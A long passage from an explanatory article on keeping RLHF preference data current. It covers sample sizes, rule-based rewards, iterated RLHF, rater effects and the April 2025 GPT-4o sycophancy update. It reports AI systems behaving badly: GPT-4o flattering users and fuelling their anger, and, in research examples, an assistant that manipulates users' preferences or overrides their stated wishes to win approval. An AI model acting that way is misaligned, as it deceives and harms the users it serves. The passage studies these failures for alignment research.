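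Small changes take many votes to detect. Suppose a developer wants to notice a fall from 60% to 55% in the share of people who prefer the short answer. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of judgments she needs in each wave is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

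The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,530 judgments per wave. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take only about 384, because the required number depends on the square of the difference.

These judgments have to be independent. If 153 people judge ten similar pairs each, someone who dislikes long answers will probably vote against them all ten times, so her votes carry less information than votes from ten different people. With a correlation of 0.1 between a person's votes, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgments, or about 2,900. A developer who tests 100 unrelated anchors separately should expect about five false alarms even if no preference has changed.

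Re-asking the same people can reduce the number. Part of the variation between two waves of strangers comes from chance differences in who takes part. A returning panel removes this, because each person's lasting tastes affect both of her answers. What matters then is how many people switch:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − d²) / d²

Here d is the net fall, still 0.05, and s is the share of people who switch in either direction. If 12.5% move from the short answer to the long one and 7.5% move the other way, s is 0.2, and the developer needs about 620 people to judge the pair twice each.

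The saving depends on people having firm views. If every rater is undecided and answers independently each time, 49% will switch, and the formula again gives about 1,530 people. The ten raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reversed 26.1% of strong preferences and 41.4% of slight ones after three days. A panel would need about 810 people at the first rate and about 1,290 at the second.

Panels have weaknesses too. If 30% of members leave between waves, the developer has to start with about 890 people to finish with 620. Those who stay may remember their earlier answers or become stricter through practice. A panel recruited years ago also misses newcomers, and on Chatbot Arena people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Replacing part of the panel at each wave brings in newcomers and helps the developer detect the effects of memory and practice. She can compare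 returning members with first-time raters, though she has to allow for differences in who stays.

Ghafouri and colleagues concede that testing every judgment in these ways would be too expensive. They suggest repeating a small subset of items, and leave open how small the subset can be before the check stops being useful.

### Separating what an answer contains from how good it is

Once the anchors show that preferences have changed, the developer has to update the rest of the dataset. Asking people to judge everything again would cost about as much as the original collection. A label such as "A beat B" is hard to update because it combines what the answers contain with how much the rater valued it. A description such as "A opens with an apology, and B does not" stays true even if people's opinion of apologies changes. If the developer stores such descriptions separately from the rule for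 scoring them, she can revise the rule and reuse the descriptions.

Mu and colleagues built such a system in 2024 because human safety data is slow and expensive to collect, and can go out of date when safety guidelines change. In one of their experiments, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no help to a user in another country. Correcting a mistake like this in comparison data often means relabelling old answers or collecting new ones. Their alternative, *rule-based rewards*, works in six steps:

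1. Researchers write a policy that says which requests are unsafe and how the model should respond to each kind. It may refuse briefly, decline with sympathy or comply.
2. They break the policy into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language".
3. They write rules that say which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable. A refusal is ideal when a user asks for malware and unacceptable when she asks the model to classify a hateful text.
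4. A language model, called the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer.
5. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the ordinary reward model's score.
6. A program adjusts the weights until the total scores put answers in the order that the rules require.

In symbols, with φᵢ for the grader's probabilities and wᵢ for the weights,

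total score = r(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

and for each pair of answers that the rules rank,

loss = max(0, 1 + total score of the worse answer − total score of the better answer)

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the ordinary reward model gives a polite refusal 1.0 and a preachy one 1.2, so it prefers the wrong answer and the loss is 1.2. The grader is 95% sure that both answers refuse. It gives the polite one a 5% chance of being judgmental and the preachy one 90%. With weights of 2 for refusing and −3 for judgmental language, the totals become

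- polite: 1.0 + 2 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 2.75
- preachy: 1.2 + 2 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.90 = 0.40

The polite answer now leads by 2.35 and the loss is zero. If the company later changes its mind about some quality, it edits the rule and refits the weights, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. It still has to repeat the reinforcement learning, which takes far longer.

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which version had written them.

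| Safety training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests that the model did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave the best balance if unsafe answers and needless refusals matter equally, but a company that considers unsafe answers much worse might still prefer the model trained on human comparisons. The rules needed much less human work, because researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader. When the team cut the human safety data to the same size, the model trained on it did slightly worse on both measures than the one trained with rules.

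In one experiment, researchers tested an update by taking a reward model trained on outdated safety data and adding the new rules to its score. A medium-sized language model trained on the old reward never refused in the style the current policy required. When trained with the rules added, it did so 75.2% of the time. The researchers also report 10% fewer needless refusals, but the column headings in their appendix don't fit all of its rows, so the change in style is the clearer result.

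The method depends heavily on the grader. On the hand-labelled answers, the largest grader judged propositions correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. Replacing the grader can therefore change a model's rewards even if the rules stay the same, so a developer should record the versions of both the grader and the rules.

### Criteria that a language model applies

Later systems use the same separation with other kinds of written criteria. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) uses Llama 3 70B to score answers against individual safety rules. When the researchers asked for a number between 0 and 1, the model nearly always returned 0, 0.5 or 1. They got finer scores by asking whether the answer follows the rule and subtracting the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes". If a rule is irrelevant, such as a rule about animal protection for a prompt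 about cybercrime, both probabilities are low and the score stays near zero.

*SAVeR²* (2026) gives its grader written guidelines for scoring a model's reasoning and final answer, which brought the grader's scores significantly closer to human scores. The system's safety reward includes separately weighted terms for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness, so a developer can change how much usefulness counts without rewriting the criteria for recognising it.

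Neither result involves a revision of the criteria. A grader that matches people's scores under the current guidelines may not follow revised ones as well, because its training also influences its scores. If a company deletes a rule that rewards detail, the grader may still favour detailed answers. The developer can check this by comparing the grader's verdicts on the anchor items, under the old and new guidelines, with fresh human votes.

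Written criteria also leave out qualities that raters notice but nobody has put into words. Mu and colleagues expect their method to be harder to apply to a task such as writing a good essay. They suggest combining rules with human comparisons, for example using a rule to forbid slang in an essay and comparisons to teach overall coherence. However, the human comparisons still go out of date.

Developers can use raters' reasons to find missing propositions. Suppose many raters start saying they rejected an answer because it "sounds like an advert", and no existing proposition covers this. The developer can write one, have the grader apply it to every stored answer, and use a modest number of new comparisons to set its weight. Mu and colleagues found that around 300 prompts per category, with four answers each, were enough to fit about 20 weights. Their rankings came from the rules, though,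 and fitting weights to inconsistent human votes would take more data.

### Public input on the written rules

*Constitutional AI* is a training method in which an AI model judges answers by a list of written principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) let members of the public help write the list. It gathered their views on Polis, an online deliberation platform, turned the views into principles, and trained a language model to follow them.

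OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people had already informed some changes to it when the company published *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller study, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking. Three answers represented different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth in its usual way.

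OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agreed with each other. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The company turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In an automated process, a model suggested new wording for the Spec, ranked the answers again under that wording, and kept suggestions that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked those changes against participants' explanations. The researcher picked up subtler points, for instance that participants would want the model to infer suicidal intent from indirect signs, but the automated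 process can handle far more people.

Public input changed the document, within limits that OpenAI set. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update*, a secondary summary, the company adopted a change on political content for a broad audience but not proposals on political content tailored to particular people or on erotica for adults. OpenAI says its internal reviewers weighed risks that rankings of single answers cannot reveal, such as mass political persuasion. This is a fair reason not to follow a survey automatically, but it means the company still makes the final decision. OpenAI also did not show participants the finished proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their views in them.

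A developer can also change a model's behaviour without editing the published text, by interpreting the text differently. The Spec says that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI acknowledges that different readings of this sentence lead to different rankings. The results of the automated process also depend on which model interprets the text.

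OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists collective alignment among the company's ways of gathering public feedback but reports no second survey. Any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The Spec usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to achieve within about three months, and training may lag behind it. Version numbers therefore matter for testing as well as training. When OpenAI measured how well successive models followed the Spec, it applied recent policies to older models, which slightly lowered those models' scores.

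OpenAI publishes a changelog and version history for its behaviour specification, so outsiders can at least see when the text changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification for models from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Without one, users of those models could not tell whether a change in behaviour was intended.

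### Privacy and expense

The extra fields make it easier to identify a rater who is listed only by a code, especially if her explanations mention her job or an illness. Surveying the same raters again adds to the risk, because someone has to keep the contact details that link each code to a person. The developer can store these contact details separately, record broad age bands instead of birthdays, and remove personal details from explanations before sharing them. The developer should also tell raters how long she will keep the link, since she can't ask them again after deleting it.

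Companies that buy judgments have to settle much of this in the contract. If a supplier assigns new rater codes to every batch, the buyer cannot follow any rater over time. Lambert warns that standard terms often forbid buyers to publish what they make with the data. He puts a small contract at about $500,000 and thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model. Some of that data is wasted because it does not fit the buyer's training system and goes stale before anyone can use it.

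Measuring a few preferences repeatedly is affordable, but the cost becomes high when there are many. Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour. If a comparison takes three minutes, 1,530 judgments take 76.5 hours and cost between about $2,100 and $6,900 in wages. Tracking 50 separate preferences with the same precision would cost between about $107,000 and $344,000 per wave, before the supplier's fees. A developer with less money could frequently check only the preferences she expects to change, such as taste in length and tone, and test the others once a year.

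## How repeated revision of preference data changes a model

A developer trains the model on new judgments, and the retrained model writes answers that also need judging. Researchers call this cycle iterated RLHF. It can keep a model up to date with what people want, but it can also magnify mistakes, because each round may build on the previous round's results.

### One round and its two purposes

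Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the cycle and the choices it involves. One round goes as follows:

1. The current language model writes two answers to each prompt in a set.
2. Raters choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developer combines the new judgments with all, some or none of the old ones.
4. She trains a reward model on the combined data.
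5. She decides whether to use this reward model alone or together with earlier ones.
6. She picks a starting point for the language model, such as its latest version, and trains it against the reward. The result writes the answers for the next round.

Developers revise preference data repeatedly, partly because training changes the model's answers. Suppose raters compare answers of 100 and 300 words, and 60% choose the longer one. The reward model learns that longer is better, and training against it produces a language model that writes 900-word answers. No rater has judged an answer that long, and most raters would find it tedious. New comparisons between 900-word and 300-word answers correct the reward model, but the old votes for 300 words over 100 are still accurate.

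The other reason is that people's preferences change. Suppose that two years later, most raters prefer 100-word answers to 300-word ones. The old votes on the same answers would now be misleading.

Old judgments help when the developer only needs to cover new kinds of answers, but they hinder training when preferences have changed. A batch of new votes can reflect both changes. If long answers start losing, they may have become far too long, or raters may now prefer brevity. Developers can distinguish these causes with anchor items, which are the same comparisons shown to raters at different times. If raters still prefer a 300-word answer to a 100-word one in 60% of votes, their taste for length has probably not changed.

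### From weekly batches to live user signals

According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic introduced iterated RLHF in 2022 because its reward model was unreliable for high-scoring answers, which were rare in the reward model's training data. Anthropic updated its models about once a week with new human judgments. It started each round from the model trained only to imitate example answers, discarding the previous round's reinforcement learning. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta also collected weekly batches of judgments on answers from recent versions of the model.

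More recent practice varies. The Amazon team behind the eight-stage recipe of 2026 collected no new human judgments. OpenAI described a more continuous process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In the year after launching GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Staff tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into one candidate. The reinforcement learning used reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users liked the answers.

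Some of these signals come from people using the product. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI uses these ratings in training. The ratings cost almost nothing, cover the prompts people really write, and can reflect changes in taste right away. But they lack most of the controls used in a rating project. Users follow no rating instructions, and only those who choose to rate are counted. They also judge answers to their own prompts, and may favor answers that agree with them.

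Thumbs-up ratings also fall when users' standards rise, as they have on Chatbot Arena. Suppose 80% of ratings were positive for an old model's concise answers, and 75% are positive for a new model's detailed ones. If users became stricter in between, lowering the positive share for any answer by ten percentage points, the detailed answers would have scored 85% by the old standard. A reward model trained on the raw ratings would still score the concise answers higher.

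### Four rounds with preferences that never change

Wolf and colleagues tested whether repeated rounds reduce overoptimisation. They used AlpacaFarm, a set of prompts and tools for simulating human feedback. In place of human ratings, they treated the scores of a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true preferences. The reward models trained on these preferences had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million.

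In each of four rounds, the simulated rater compared answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers tried several options for each of the developer's choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Judgments | The newest round only, all rounds together, or a sample from all rounds that keeps the total at 1,000 |
| Reward | The newest reward model, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one model made by averaging their weights |
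| Starting model | The model that has only imitated examples, the latest trained model, or a blend |

Repeated rounds greatly reduced overoptimisation, though some remained under every option the researchers tried. In the first round, the true score rose and then collapsed as the language model moved further from its starting point, falling below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the imitation stage still had positive true scores at that distance. The reward model's scores also moved closer to the true ones. Most methods improved little after the third round.

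Keeping all the judgments worked best, followed by a sample from all rounds, which did slightly better than the newest round alone. The full set may have done best mostly because it was larger. By the fourth round it held about 4,000 comparisons, while the others held about 1,000 each. A test with 4,000 comparisons of the newest model's answers would show whether the older comparisons help for any reason besides quantity.

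Combining small reward models did not make up for having less data, but with 160 million parameters, using the average or the lowest score improved results considerably and came close to the result from keeping all the judgments. The researchers set the penalty for moving away from the starting model very low, with β = 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points. This made overoptimisation easy to see, but a developer with a stronger penalty would probably see less of it.

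The simulated rater's preferences were the same in every round. The experiment therefore shows how well iteration covers new answers, but not how well it follows people who change their minds. If they do change their minds, keeping everything can be the worst option. Suppose 60% of votes favoured long answers in each of three rounds, and only 40% do in the fourth. The four rounds together give

(0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.55

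The combined data still favours long answers, and so does an equal sample from each round. Two more rounds at 40% would only produce a tie. Training on the newest round alone would pick up the change immediately, but with a quarter of the data. Giving old judgments less weight, as non-stationary DPO does, is a compromise.

### Where the language model restarts

Restarting from the imitation model was the safest choice in the experiments. Models that continued from the latest version often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, so a better reward model was evidently not enough to undo the effects of earlier training. With sampled judgments, their average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, while models that used the same sampling method but restarted from the imitation model improved every round.

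The blend takes a weighted average of two models' parameters:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous trained model

With η = 0.5, training begins halfway between where the last round started and where it finished. Blended models improved steadily on average, but blending did not fix the runs that had overoptimised badly. Blended models did better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that after more rounds they might match or overtake models restarted from the imitation stage. Restarting from that stage every round also discards whatever useful training the earlier rounds achieved.

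Continuing training from the latest model also makes its answers less varied, even if the reward is accurate. In theory, each round multiplies the starting model's probability for an answer by e^(r/β). These multiplications accumulate if every round starts from the last trained model and measures its penalty from there. In the moon-landing example, the votes stay at 60–40 in every round, the score gap is 0.41, β = 1, and the first model is equally likely to write either answer.

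| Round | Share of rocket stories, restarting from the first model | Share of rocket stories, continuing from the latest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 77% |
| 4 | 60% | 84% |

The minority's answer is disappearing even though nobody has changed their mind. This also affects the next round of data, because if the model writes two independent answers to the prompt, the chance that they include one of each kind falls from 48% after the first round to 28% after the fourth. Raters then get fewer chances to choose the Apollo facts, so a later shift towards them would take longer to notice. A developer can counteract this by deliberately including varied answers, as Zhang and colleagues did for Community Alignment.

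### Changing the raters and the labels

A cleaner way to measure the effect of revised data is to train the same model once on the original judgments and again on the revised ones. Mu and colleagues came close to this when they added new safety rules to a reward model trained on outdated data, which changed how the resulting language model refused requests. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a broader set of comparisons with human ratings. They varied who gave the ratings and how the ratings were processed, but not when they were collected.

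The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Many of the answers were offensive because they came from a model without safety training. About three people on average rated each of the 1,761 answers, and their scores differed in 85% of cases. The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models on different versions of these ratings, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

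The researchers report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, where 18% is the difference in odds. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. If 40% of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 35% of men did. The differences of 27% and 44% reported for conservative and Black raters' ratings of emotional awareness are also differences in odds.

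Swapping one group of raters for another changed the trained models slightly. Each group contributed the same number of ratings.

| Raters whose ratings trained the models | Result |
|---|---|
| Women instead of men | Toxicity 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness 4.9 points higher |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness 4.6 points higher |

In each case, the group that had rated the original answers more harshly produced the models with better scores. The scores depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates toxicity and emotional awareness, so they don't show that this group's judgments were more correct. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 answers. The reported effects also come from replacing one group entirely with the other. If the effects are proportional to the mix, going from half women to 60%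 women would lower toxicity by only about 0.35 points. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, so choosing different raters from the same group could change the result.

How disagreement was handled made a larger difference. Ali and colleagues processed the same toxicity ratings in five ways, trained models on each version, and compared these models with the original ones.

| What the researchers kept | Fall in toxicity |
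|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 points |
| The average for each answer | 22.9 points |
| The majority rating | 15.8 points |
| The first rater's rating | 14.6 points |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 3.9 points |

They conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but the amount of data could explain part of the pattern. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings, keeping one per answer gives at most 1,761, and raters agreed completely on only about 15% of answers. Averaging is a more informative comparison because it also leaves one label per answer, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating and clearly better than the majority vote. If two raters give a toxicity score of 2 and one gives 5, the majority label is 2 and the average is 3, so the average preserves some of the third rater's objection.

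The rating scale mattered less. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 22.5 for three-point and 19.8 for two-point ratings. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original answers, and for the two-point scale they dropped everyone who had answered "neutral". The comparison therefore shows how much smaller the reduction is when a developer simplifies existing ratings, but not how people would have answered a yes-or-no question.

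Adding a second kind of judgment weakened the effect of the first. Models trained only on toxicity ratings became 24.3 points less toxic. When ratings of emotional awareness were added, toxicity fell by only 15.9 points, and emotional awareness was not significantly higher than with toxicity ratings alone. Training only on emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 14.6 points, roughly as much as the combined training. Developers who add a new signal therefore have to check the behaviour their old signals were controlling as well as the behaviour they hope to improve.

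### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem on a much larger scale. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI says the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI gave two explanations within a week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The software developer Simon Willison called this explanation "relatively thin", but in his post *2nd May 2025* he welcomed the second as far more detailed.

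In its fuller account, OpenAI says it combined several changes in one update, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably strengthened the effect because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

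Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the main score plus the user rating times a weight w.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| w = 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

The flattering answer wins once w exceeds 0.8. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model would give the flattering answer 18% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. The main signal still favours honesty as much as before, but it has less influence on the result.

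Testing the changes separately can miss their combined effect. If the honest answer leads the flattering one by 0.5 and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.2, any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.3. All three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. OpenAI reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

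The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it counted, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training. If people rate flattery too highly, the error raises both the model's reward in training and its test result. Including more users would have measured the same error more precisely. A better check would have used judgments that do not depend on users' immediate reactions, such as experts' views on whether the advice was sound, or ratings collected a week later.

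OpenAI also noticed too late that people were using the model differently. It says many had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Flattery does much more harm in a reply to someone who is about to quit her job or stop seeing her family than in an answer about spreadsheets, so a test built around the previous year's prompts would not show how serious the problem had become.

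By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a temporary fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would test for sycophancy before each release, block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the metrics look good, and let some volunteers try updates early. It also planned to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could reduce the reward for pleasant but useless replies, though a model can also keep people satisfied by changing what they want.

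The episode is strong evidence that an update can pass a company's tests and still behave badly, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish how much weight it gave each signal. It also did not publish results for a version trained without the user ratings, which would show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

### Users who want the old model back

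Removing an unpopular trait can upset the people who liked it. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), many users in April 2025 found GPT-4o's flattery so excessive that they called the model unusable. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users objected that the new model was cold, that it had forgotten its rapport with them, and that it could not follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. The two groups may well have been different people. A poll that averaged their views could suggest that GPT-4o's tone was about right, even though few people in either group would have agreed.

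The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* reports an analysis of 1,482 posts from a campaign to keep GPT-4o. People described losing the model much as they might describe a friend's death. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers and, as IOL (2025) reported, promised to make GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

A larger study covers this change and an earlier one to the companion app Replika. In February 2023, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors, Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic roleplay. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, describe how chatbots that had gone along with such conversations began replying "let's change the subject". Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that De Freitas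 and colleagues later analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update.

| Share of posts | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Mentioned mental health, among posts about losing an attachment | About 20% | About 15% |

Reactions also differed within each forum. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises this comparison, reports that signs of poor mental health and a wish to get the old version back were more common among users who saw the chatbot as someone they were attached to. The same update may be an improvement for someone who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets.

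The figures do not show how many users were upset. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and an update can change who posts. Suppose a forum normally has 1,000 posts a month, 130 of them negative, and 400 more complaints appear after an update. The negative share rises from 13% to 38%, even if the existing posters feel the same as before. The researchers also counted words such as "depressed" but did not assess anyone's health.

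In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases in which a company changed or ended an AI companion, including the April update and the withdrawal of GPT-4o. For 19 of them, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. To account for unrelated events, they tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa over the same periods. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several of these reactions were stronger when a change removed or severely limited the ways people kept up the relationship, or when the company gave them little help with the transition.

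Like the other study, this one is limited because Reddit users choose whether to post. Fourteen days is also too short to show whether people got used to the change. Neither study isolates the effect of new preference data, because Replika removed a feature and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in much more than tone. Both studies show that some people strongly prefer the version they know, which a developer won't learn by having raters compare two answers from models they haven't used before.

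Companies can make changes easier to accept by warning users or giving them a choice. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they were warned before an interaction with an AI ended. Seven weeks after its update, Replika let people who had joined before February 2023 return to the old version. OpenAI acknowledged that with 500 million weekly users "a single default can't capture every preference", and announced a choice of personalities. Such options let a company change its default for new users without forcing the change on everyone. They are less suitable when the old behaviour was harmful, since the people most attached to a flattering model may also be the ones it harms most.

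## When an AI system changes the preferences it learns from

Anchor items, discounting and regular retraining help a developer follow preferences that change for reasons unrelated to the AI system, but they help much less when the system causes the change. If positive ratings of an assistant rise from 70% to 80%, its answers may have improved, or its users may have become easier to please. Training on the ratings rewards the assistant equally in both cases.

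Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about her diet. It therefore ignores her request and supports her unhealthy eating, and she does end up satisfied. Giving older judgments less weight would make this worse, because her recent approval would count for more than her original request.

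### A model in which preferences can move

Researchers usually describe an AI system's choices with a *Markov decision process*. The world is in some state, the system acts, the state changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add a second part to the state, θ, which stands for everything in a person's mind that affects her judgment, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change θ as well as the outside world:

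probability of (next state, next θ), given (state, θ, action)

Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same step can get different scores from the same person at different times.

Their main example is Bob, who initially dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. He scores the AI's actions according to his views at the time.

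| Bob's current views | The AI does nothing | The AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each given at the moment of the step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 once and +100 on each later step:

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100H − 200

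Over two steps, the AI collects 20 points of approval by doing nothing and 0 by influencing Bob. Over three steps, it collects 30 by doing nothing and 100 by influencing him, and over ten steps, 100 and 800. Converting Bob is the best way to collect approval over any period longer than two steps, so nobody has to give the AI that aim.

Even if the numbers are right and Bob scores each step at 100 after conversion instead of 10, calling him better off assumes that a score from the converted Bob is worth as much as the same score from the original Bob, and that adding them makes sense. Scores learned from different groups of raters have no common unit, and the same may be true of one person before and after a change. Letting the original Bob object more strongly doesn't settle the matter, because if he could lower his −100 to −10,000 to protect himself, the converted Bob could raise his +100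 in response.

Planning only one or two steps ahead would protect Bob, but it wouldn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets clicks right away but makes users trust the site less later, and a system that optimizes only for immediate clicks doesn't account for that loss. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason. Chatbots can have the same problem within a single answer. Raters usually judge an answer after reading all of it, so an answer that flatters them or hides a weakness can change their judgment.

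### Why initial preferences are not a safe standard

An obvious remedy is to score all of the AI's actions by the preferences Bob had at the start, but this can keep him stuck in those preferences. If he starts with his original views, the AI leaves him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects his preferences, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he then loses interest on his own, the AI will win him back, because its actions are still scored by his old views. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Collecting his preferences again may not free him, since he will ask for more conspiracy theories as long as he is locked in.

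This can block changes that a person would welcome. In another of their examples, Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought and uses a therapy chatbot trained on his current preferences. The chatbot encourages those patterns, which he might have come to question without it.

Scoring everything by a person's initial preferences doesn't even stop an AI system from changing that person. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that scores everything by this ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, and every further step scores −10 by his new preferences. The AI keeps encouraging him anyway, because the young Derek would have approved.

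A developer also can't work out from the scores alone which preferences should count. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are exactly the same. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might be glad if it got Diana off the couch, and a rule based only on the scores has to treat them the same way.

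### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should score an AI's behaviour.

| Objective | What the AI maximises | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score under the person's preferences at that step | Converts Bob, because later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | All steps scored by the person's last preferences | Ignores every earlier objection, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
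| Initial reward | All steps scored by the person's first preferences | Locks people in, or makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts | Steps scored by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on improving on that path, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only with behaviour that leaves the path of preferences unchanged | May leave the AI little to do |
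| Myopic reward | The score of the next step only | Serves clickbait and cannot plan |
| Privileged reward | All steps scored by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Improvements that every set of preferences the person could reach accepts | One objection can rule out everything except doing nothing |

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal, and the second half of its name stands for "unambiguous desirability". It allows a way of behaving only if

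total score under R_θ ≥ total score of doing nothing under R_θ, for every θ the person could reach

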